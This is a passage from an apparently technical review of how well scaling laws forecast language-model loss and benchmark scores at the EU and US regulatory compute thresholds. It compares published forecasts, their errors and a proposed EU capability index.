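| Videau and colleagues, three largest runs of their own | about 10^22 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 25.1-billion-parameter model | 2 to 7 × 10^22 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 3.2 to 3.7 |

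Larger tests exist, including OpenAI's prediction of the loss of its 2023 model, GPT-4. But no test in the table extrapolated as far as the distance from its own largest run to 10^25 FLOP. Ajroldi and colleagues say that success over roughly one order of magnitude leaves it unclear whether such laws hold at much larger scales.

### How much a small error matters

Loss changes slowly with compute, so even an error of half a per cent matters. In the particle-physics test, the last tripling of compute lowered the measured loss by 0.67%, so the worst forecast error was equivalent to about a threefold difference in compute.

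For language models the loss falls faster. Ajroldi and colleagues estimate the best loss at compute C as

L = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084)

If this curve held up to the legal thresholds, the loss would fall from 1.51 at 10^25 FLOP to 1.43 at 10^26, a drop of just under 6%. Skaling's 0.60% error would be about a tenth of that drop, and the Hoffmann formula's 2.34% about two fifths. Skaling is accurate enough to plan a training run, but the Hoffmann formula's error would leave a forecaster rather unsure how much the tenfold increase in compute had lowered the loss.

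It is harder to judge how a lower loss affects a model's abilities. Uslu and colleagues fine-tuned their models to pick out jets that come from top quarks. Between the smallest and the largest of the five test models, the pretraining loss fell by 3.5%, but accuracy rose only from 94.31% to 94.33%. A stricter measure improved more. When set to catch half of the top-quark jets, the smallest model wrongly accepted one in 616 of the other jets and the largest one in 651. This measure did not follow the loss exactly either, since the second-smallest model had a lower loss than the smallest but did slightly worse, at one in 606.

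The average loss can also hide a large change in a rare skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some difficult kind of reasoning, and a larger model cuts its loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The average loss would fall by 0.002, or 0.1% if it started at 2. That is less than half the mean error in the particle-physics test, so a loss forecast could be as accurate as any in these experiments and still fail to predict the change.

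## Experiments that extrapolate task performance

Task scores are harder to forecast than training loss. With a fixed training recipe, researchers have predicted benchmark scores to within a few percentage points for models with roughly seven to twenty times as much compute as the models they used to fit their forecasts. Over similar increases in compute, other forecasts for single benchmarks have had large errors. Developers have also published score forecasts for two models above the EU threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both forecasts covered at least a thousandfold increase in compute.

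### Direct and two-step forecasts

A direct forecast fits one curve from training compute to the score. Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, used

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the score rises towards 100%. The curve can rise slowly at first, steepen and then flatten, as real scores often do.

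The team first rescaled multiple-choice scores to remove the effect of guessing. If guessing gets 25%, a raw score of 25% becomes 0 and a raw score of 55% becomes 0.40.

In an invented example, the largest fitted run used 6 × 10^21 FLOP and has a rescaled score of 0.30. With α = 0.20, the formula predicts 0.44 at 6.7 times that compute, 0.76 at 10^25 FLOP and 0.84 at 10^26. With α = 0.25, it predicts 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. Choosing the wrong exponent would shift the forecast by 3 points at 6.7 times the compute, 7 points at the 10^25 threshold and 6 points at the 10^26 threshold. The error stays modest because both curves are approaching 100%, so the larger risk that far beyond the fitted runs is that the formula or the recipe stops applying.

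A two-step forecast, like Meta's for the ARC Challenge science questions, goes by way of the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicted the loss with a version of the Hoffmann formula and then converted it with

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The error is the share of questions the model gets wrong, L is the loss on held-out web text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. When the loss is very high, the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, the second term grows and the error drops.

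The extra step lets a forecaster put many different runs on one curve, because models that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size or in the amount of training text. However, an error in the predicted loss carries over into the score. If a benchmark score rises by 12 points while the loss falls along Ajroldi and colleagues' curve from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, Skaling's 0.60% error in the loss causes an error of a little over 1 point in the predicted score, and the Hoffmann formula's 2.34% error causes one of about 5 points. Any error in the curve that converts loss to score is additional.

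Krajewski and colleagues compared the two methods on their own runs. Their direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. On ARC Challenge, one of the two-step curves fitted the smaller runs better than a direct curve with a break but extrapolated worse. These results favour the direct method, but the same team proposed the direct formula, and the two-step method might have done better with a more carefully chosen intermediate measure.

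### Averages and single benchmarks

The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. For their main test, they fitted runs that used 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, with a range from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The EU threshold is about 1,700 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and the American threshold is about 17,000 times.

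They fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. A forecaster therefore has to wait until scores on a benchmark have started to improve with scale. Training data also mattered, which a forecast based on compute alone would miss. When the team trained a set of models only on web text, general question answering still improved with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

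Gadre and colleagues extrapolated further, but for the average error across 17 tasks. The largest model they used to make the forecast had 1.4 billion parameters and took about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, by the 6ND formula. They predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with about 24 times as much compute, or about 20 times the compute of all the fitted runs combined. They made this forecast for each of three training datasets, and were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the measured error rate.

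Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. For HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, the three forecasts missed by 26%, 80% and 82%. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a miss of 82% means the forecast was either about 55% or about 5%. Averaging across tasks reduces the error because forecasts that are too high on some tasks offset forecasts that are too low on others. An average forecast is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model will be better overall, but less useful to a regulator concerned about one dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks.

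The choice of tasks also made the average easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This rule is fair because a forecaster could apply it before training a larger model. But it removes the tasks that small models cannot do at all, for which a forecast would often be most valuable.

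In one of their checks, scores were much harder to predict than loss. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest remaining run used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/280 of the target's compute. From those small runs, they still predicted the target's loss to within 0.7%, but the error in the forecast of the 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

### Tasks that require a written answer

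None of the 46 tasks required the model to write out a solution. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied two benchmarks that do, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They tested Pythia, a family of eight openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. They measured the pass rate, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, and fitted a power law plus a floor to its negative logarithm.

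They then ran backtests on GSM8K, forecasting the performance of the largest Pythia model, at 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, from models with progressively less compute. For one attempt or a hundred attempts per problem, the forecasts were useful only if the largest fitted model's compute was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's. For 10,000 attempts, it had to be within about one and a half. When the gap was smaller, the error for one attempt levelled off at roughly 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so a true pass rate of 5% would be forecast as about 4% or 7%.

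The limit of two orders of magnitude comes from one model family and 128 problems, so another family could have a different limit. If the same limit applied at the regulatory thresholds, a forecast for 10^25 FLOP would need fitted models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, and a forecast for 10^26 would need at least 10^24. Both amounts are far more compute than the fitted runs used in the experiments with smaller models.

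Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues got more stable results with a different predictor, the probability each model assigned to a correct reference solution. They fitted a curve relating that probability to the pass rate, and its constants barely changed even when they used only models about five orders of magnitude below the target. The forecasts were about as accurate as the others. This is encouraging for the second step of a two-step forecast, but a forecaster would still have to use compute to predict the probability a future model will assign to the solutions.

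*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea. The researchers gave a model solutions written by a stronger model and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example whether the correct token was among its five most likely choices. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the tokens in a solution fairly well, so these measurements can improve before its benchmark score does. The researchers combined the measurements into 80 candidate measures and used early results to choose one for each benchmark.

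The researchers tested the method on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from ordinary loss and 5.5 for one from compute. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early training steps well, with R² above 0.9, but the new method's forecast missed by 0.3 points and the other two by about 10. One of the older methods did better than the new one on five of the ten benchmarks.

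This experiment extrapolated along a single training run, so the model's size and design never changed. Patel and colleagues list extrapolation across model sizes as an open question. They report training steps rather than FLOP. If each step processed 4 million tokens, the fitted part of the run would have used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the whole run about 2.4 × 10^23, which would put the whole run 1.6 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 2.6 below the American one.

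The neural network from Hu and colleagues also predicted scores later in the same training run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves based on loss. A version given only the model's earlier scores beat the logistic curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. This suggests that the average loss leaves out much of what determines a particular score.

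### Why loss and scores come apart

On multiple-choice tests, a large part of the problem comes from the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from the model's raw output to its score:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability is closely related to the training loss.
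2. The scoring program discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and the model gets a point if that option is correct.

More training usually raises the probability of the correct answer, but it can also raise the probability of a tempting wrong one. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 2%, 4% and 8% to the correct answer. They assign 1%, 5% and 6% to one wrong option, and almost nothing to the other options. The logarithm of the correct answer's probability rises steadily, but the first and third models answer correctly while the second does not.

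Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions tracked training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer correlated with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled that probability over the listed options, the share fell to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong reduced it further. The same pattern appeared on the other benchmarks. The largest model in the study used about 10^23 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and three below the American one.

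They argue that averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the correct option has the highest probability. But Krajewski and colleagues predicted the overall ARC Challenge score to within 0.7 points. Both can be true if the effect of the wrong options is irregular on each question but changes smoothly when averaged over the whole test, at least while the training data stay the same. New training data could make a model favor different wrong answers, which the old curve would not predict.

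Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, so this might be possible. However, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

### How often scores follow a smooth trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots scores against loss for the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth and predictable curve. On the others, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

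The 39% figure describes curve shapes in one collection of fairly small models, not the success rate of a forecasting method. The largest of those models used about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP, 3.1 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 4.1 below the American one. Some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for every model in the set. Krajewski and colleagues got better results with larger models, twelve popular benchmarks and a rule that excluded scores near chance. Together, the two studies suggest that smooth trends are common on benchmarks the fitted models can already partly do, but that forecasters should not assume a smooth trend for a new task.

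Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in the experimental set-up could alter a trend. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one group's experiments but rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data. The two groups used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer options. Removing wrong options could well change the curve if they matter as much as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found.

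A two-step forecast can also depend on which text is used to measure loss, a choice separate from the task itself. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models improved sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code. The models and their scores were the same in both comparisons.

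Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend across a group of models with similar losses, but a trend appeared across the wider range of losses in Gadre and colleagues' models. Failure to find a trend may therefore mean only that the models were too similar.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose quickly. If such jumps are common, a forecast from small models could miss the abilities that worry regulators.

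Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many jumps in task performance come from how researchers score the test. Gadre and colleagues repeat the central calculation, in which an answer is ten tokens long, the model must get every token right to earn a point, and its chance of success is the same for each token.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
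| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The chance of getting each token right improves gradually, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a 0.1% success rate would usually get nothing right, so its early progress wouldn't show up in the score. A forecaster could detect that progress by scoring each token separately, or by running thousands of attempts and plotting the logarithm of the pass rate.

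The argument explains some sudden gains, but probably not all. On multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities of the options. It did little to restore the link with compute, because it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. They also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who reported that scores became predictable only once training loss fell below a certain level. Lourie and colleagues mention another study in which some jumps remained whichever measure the researchers chose.

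Both sides can agree that a score may jump while an underlying quantity improves smoothly, but they dispute whether such a quantity always exists. A smooth quantity helps with a forecast at 10^25 FLOP only if researchers know what to measure and can detect progress in models trained with perhaps 10^22 FLOP. The jump still matters in practice. If a task needs a complete and correct program, users get little from a model that writes 90% of the tokens correctly, and they may notice a large change when that figure reaches 99%.

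### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size or training compute, but outside estimates put the compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-4*, calls it the company's first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance.

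OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and reported that the forecast was accurate. By the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest of these models used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Taking the logarithm, as the token calculation suggests, makes gradual progress visible even when pass rates are low. The forecast covered only some of the problems, so its accuracy may not extend to the full benchmark.

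The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, for which extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of the outcome. In one question, a man has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, so the bet is a bad one even if he wins. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did much better.

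Meta's two-step forecast of Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge was slightly too low. The first step in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* predicted loss from compute, extrapolating to 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small training runs used to fit the curve.

Only the first curve had to cover that whole distance. For the second, from loss to score, Meta added its older Llama 2 models. The largest of them used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 45 times less than Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), a study of released models. Meta had therefore already seen how scores on this benchmark change at fairly low losses. Llama 2 also had different training data and a different tokenizer. Meta could still use its models on the same curve, which is a better result than Hu and colleagues had when they applied their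 curves to other model families.

The prediction was also easier because ARC Challenge was nearly saturated for a model of this size. Most S-shaped curves that were already high would have given a score near the top. A similarly accurate prediction on a benchmark where the model answered about half the questions correctly would be stronger evidence.

These two successes show that a forecast across three or more orders of magnitude can work, including one that ends above 10^25 FLOP. But the developers chose which forecasts to publish, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate without a list of all the forecasts they made. If a developer tried five benchmarks, and each independently had a 39% chance of following a smooth trend, it would have at least one success to report 92% of the time. Nothing indicates that OpenAI or Meta chose their examples this way, and OpenAI did report Hindsight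 Neglect.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted to predict future capabilities "increasingly far in advance" and called this critical for safety. Outsiders could judge progress towards that goal if developers named the benchmarks and predicted a range for each score before training a model, then published every result. The models would also need to be recent. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B date from 2023 and 2024, and a curve from compute to score that worked for them may not apply to models that get more of their ability from post-training. Gadre and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues also left post-training out of their experiments.

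### How far each forecast reached

The errors below are in different units. Gadre and colleagues report them as percentages of the measured error rate, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues as percentages of the logarithm of the pass rate. The last two columns start from the largest fitted run, where the extrapolation begins. In the row for Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, this is the smallest such run that still gave useful forecasts.

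| Forecast | Largest fitted run (FLOP) | Distance predicted | Error | Orders of magnitude to 10^25 | Orders of magnitude to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | 6 × 10^21 | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Patel and colleagues, ten benchmarks within one run | 1.3 × 10^22 (estimate) | 18 times | 2.4 points on average | 2.9 | 3.9 |
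| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | 2.4 × 10^20 | 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gadre and colleagues, four single tasks | 2.4 × 10^20 | 24 times | 2% to 82% | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, GSM8K | about 2 × 10^20 | about 100 times | about 10% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI, part of HumanEval | about 2 × 10^22 (estimate) | at least 1,000 times | reported as accurate | 2.7 | 3.7 |
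| Meta, ARC Challenge | 10^22 for the first step | 3,800 times | slightly too low | 3.0 | 4.0 |

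## Comparisons across released models

Charts of AI progress usually plot the benchmark scores of released models against their training compute, with a curve fitted to the points and a vertical line at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A scaling law fitted across released models is called an observational scaling law. The models come from many developers, who used different data, designs and methods and released them in different years, so the curve mixes the effect of compute with everything else that changed. The advantage of this approach is that many research teams can test released models, while few can afford to train their own series near 10^25 FLOP.

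### From many benchmarks to a few components

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed the best-known method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models, which are models that have had no post-training to turn them into assistants. The models came from 21 families. A family, such as Llama 2, is a group of models that one developer trained at several sizes with a similar recipe.

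The first step is principal component analysis, a standard way to replace many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum on which the models differ most, the second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the first component alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. A higher score on any benchmark raises the first component, so it is a rough measure of general ability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly emphasizes code.

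The second step relates each component to compute, separately for each family:

S = θ log C + ν

S is the component score and C is training compute. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families. Within families that kept a consistent recipe, the first component rose in a nearly straight line, with R² above 0.9, although some of these lines are fitted to only three or four models. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Llama 2, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta.

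The third step predicts a harder task from the components:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here σ is the logistic S-curve, and all families share the same constants. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen had found in 2024 that a logistic curve also worked best for predicting benchmark scores from scale. To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's predicted ability into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A model from a family more efficient than Llama 2 therefore appears further right on their charts than it would if plotted by its actual compute.

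### Tests on larger models

The models with known compute were trained with between 1.3 × 10^20 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the largest was 0.2 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 1.2 below the American one. For most tests, the team fitted its curves to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. This cutoff is 2.1 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 3.1 below the American one. For the two arithmetic tasks, the team used a quarter of this cutoff, because too many of the models below the original one already had near-perfect scores.

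The table compares the typical error of predictions from the components with that of predictions from a single curve of score against compute. The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Task | Error using compute | Error using components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
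| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, with step-by-step reasoning | 19 | 7 |

Earlier researchers had called the first four tasks emergent. With dozens of models on the chart instead of five or so, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves.

The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the compute of the largest model used to fit the formulas. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, the error in this check was about 8 points for predictions from the components and 21 points for predictions from compute.

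The predictions past the EU threshold use components derived from the larger model's own benchmark scores, so they are not extrapolations from compute. Llama 3.1 405B had to be trained and tested on the standard benchmarks before the formula could predict its score on another one. The method is useful for that purpose. It predicted GPT-4's results on AgentBench, a set of tasks that require a series of actions, to within a point or two, even though no one outside OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 had used. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained requires the second step, where the slope depends on the model family and is unknown for the next family. Ruan and colleagues therefore say that their laws do not carry over directly to decisions about pre-training. The errors in the compute column are more relevant to a chart that marks a legal threshold.

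### What a slope across models measures

Four of Meta's models show why the results in the compute column are so poor. The figures come from Ruan and colleagues. HumanEval is the programming benchmark that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1 trillion | 12.8% |
| Llama 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion | 23.2% |
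| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 15 trillion | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion | 52.4% |

From the first model to the last, compute grows 157-fold and the score rises by about 40 points, or 18 points per tenfold increase. But 15 of those points come between Llama 65B and Llama 3 8B, whose compute differs by a factor of only 1.3. Within the first generation, a tenfold increase adds about 9 points, and within Llama 3 it adds about 15. A developer who scaled up either recipe expecting 18 points per tenfold increase would probably gain less. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line through models of different ages includes some of the gains from better methods. These four models illustrate the bias but are too few to show how large it usually is.

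Training data can matter more than a large difference in compute. GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen1.5-4B were each trained with about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Qwen1.5-4B, a smaller model trained on five times as much text, scored 57%.

The bias can also make compute look less useful than it is. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 49% on HumanEval with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while Llama 2 70B scored 30% with 37 times as much. This is partly because Microsoft trained the Phi models on text generated by other models, and the listed compute excludes the compute used to generate that text. Adding a few small, efficient models like this to a chart flattens the slope.

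Adding release date to the formula helps only if some old models used a lot of compute and some new ones used little. Otherwise date and compute rise together, and the data cannot separate their effects on scores. Comparing models within a family avoids much of this problem. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier approach for ignoring systematic differences between families. But developers sometimes change the data or the method between sizes, so even comparisons within a family are not controlled experiments.

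### The best score at each level of compute

Post-training adds another source of variation, because hundreds of models can be post-trained from the same base model and score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best post-trained models reach at each level of compute, rather than the average score, and counts only the compute used to train the base model.

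The study used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and tested roughly 2,000 more. The paper gives the number of added models as 2,000 in one place and 2,400 in another, and its breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. The six benchmarks cover following instructions, mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

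Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, the score that 98% of models at that level do not exceed. A curve through the single best model at each level would be misleading, because the maximum rises simply because more people try, and it can reflect a model tuned to the test. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. The fitted curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models lie above it.

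At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one, the boundary was 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest MATH problems and 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest commonly used base models had about 70 billion parameters and took around 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, judging by the figure for Llama 3 70B.

The team tested the boundary on later models by dividing the leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitting the curve on one period and checking it on the next. They used only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so the test shows whether a curve remains valid as methods change but gives no evidence about larger models.

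On average, the share of new models below the S-shaped boundary was 2.2 percentage points away from the intended 98%. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, and a more flexible curve by 2.4. The error stayed within 2 points throughout on four of the six benchmarks, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of stability.

A boundary can be much too high and still have a small error on this measure. For example, every new model would fall below a boundary drawn 30 points too high, so the share would be 100%, an error of only 2 points. The team also reported the penalty from its fitting method, which, unlike the share, depends on how far each score is from the curve. On later models, that penalty was about 21% lower for the S-shaped boundary than for the flat line, so knowing a model's compute helped somewhat.

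The boundary moved most on the hardest MATH problems, where more new models than expected scored above the old curve. The boundary for instruction following also moved, mainly between the first two periods. Zhang and colleagues tested some models themselves, including some released as late as March 2026. For these models, the old boundaries still held on the other benchmarks but not on MATH, where most of the gains were among high-compute models.

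A second analysis used model size instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures are estimates from a fitted curve, and newer models of the same size may have trained on much more text. Still, a forecaster who used the early MATH boundary to predict what later models of this size could do would have guessed far too low.

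Post-training probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and instruction following, so better post-training had more room to raise the latter two scores. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPQA scores rose with compute among the smaller set of leading commercial models with published or estimated compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and on a mock mathematics competition showed no such pattern.

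### Practice on test-like tasks

Developers can also raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the test, which need not be cheating. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice test, even if none of the test questions were among them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued that such training distorts comparisons between models and claims about emergence. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, it can make scores look more predictable from compute, and it ties scores to release date if newer models have had more of it.

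Suppose an older and a newer model are equally good at mathematics, but only the newer one has practised answering in the format of the test, and it scores 10 points higher as a result. If it was also trained with ten times the compute, a chart of score against compute would show a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase, even though the extra compute didn't cause the gain. One way to check would be to give both models the same practice before testing.

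Contamination, in which a model sees the actual test questions in training, is a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, by comparing models released before and after the questions came out. They used each model's score on an older set of problems, MATH-500, to predict its AIME score. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The comparison would not detect general practice on competition problems, because that would raise both scores.

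### Persuasion

Benchmarks of this kind have answer keys, but researchers studying political persuasion, an ability with more direct social consequences, have to measure whether people change their minds. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) relates the persuasiveness of language models to the logarithm of their size. In the title of another 2024 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the pattern for single messages as "diminishing returns".

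The two descriptions are compatible because, under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of persuasion, so each additional parameter adds less than the one before. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tenfold larger model shifts opinion by one more percentage point. A developer following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice would make a model only about 3.2 times larger when going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the gain would be about half a point.

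A slope measured across released chatbots would have the same weakness as the slope across Meta's models, because larger chatbots may also be newer and have better post-training. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, researchers would need to give one base model several kinds of post-training, and give the same post-training to base models of several sizes.

Later work has moved from single messages to conversations, in which a model can respond to a person's objections. This work includes *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also by Hackenburg and colleagues, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The result in the second title describes how persuasive current systems are. It would be equally consistent with a steep slope, a shallow slope or a large contribution from post-training, so it does not show what another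 tenfold increase in compute would do.

### A proposed capability index for the EU

The EU threshold creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests measuring these capabilities directly, using the component method from Ruan and colleagues. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

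In their worked example, they tested 33 models on four benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale and calculated the first component. A regulator could then score any new model with a simple formula:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark score is entered as a fraction between 0 and 1. Only the hardest subset of GPQA and the hardest level of MATH are used. Adjusted for the spread of their scores, the four benchmarks have almost equal weight, so a plain average would rank the models similarly.

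The regulator would pick a reference model and use its score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A developer would run the cheaper tests first and stop if the model did poorly. The regulator would revise the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, so a model could lose its high-impact status as the most advanced models improved.

The index and the compute threshold can classify the same model differently. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but scores 0.52 on the index, below the cut-off. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11, above the cut-off. At 72 billion parameters, it would have needed about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, about 50% more than Llama 3 had.

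These placements are only illustrative, and Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept with known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of space before answering. Their data also show the small Llama 2 7B chat model scoring 73% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 45% for Llama 3.1 405B, which is hard to believe. Leaving out any one benchmark swapped the order of only about 4% of model pairs, but this check would not catch a model that failed for technical reasons on several benchmarks at once.

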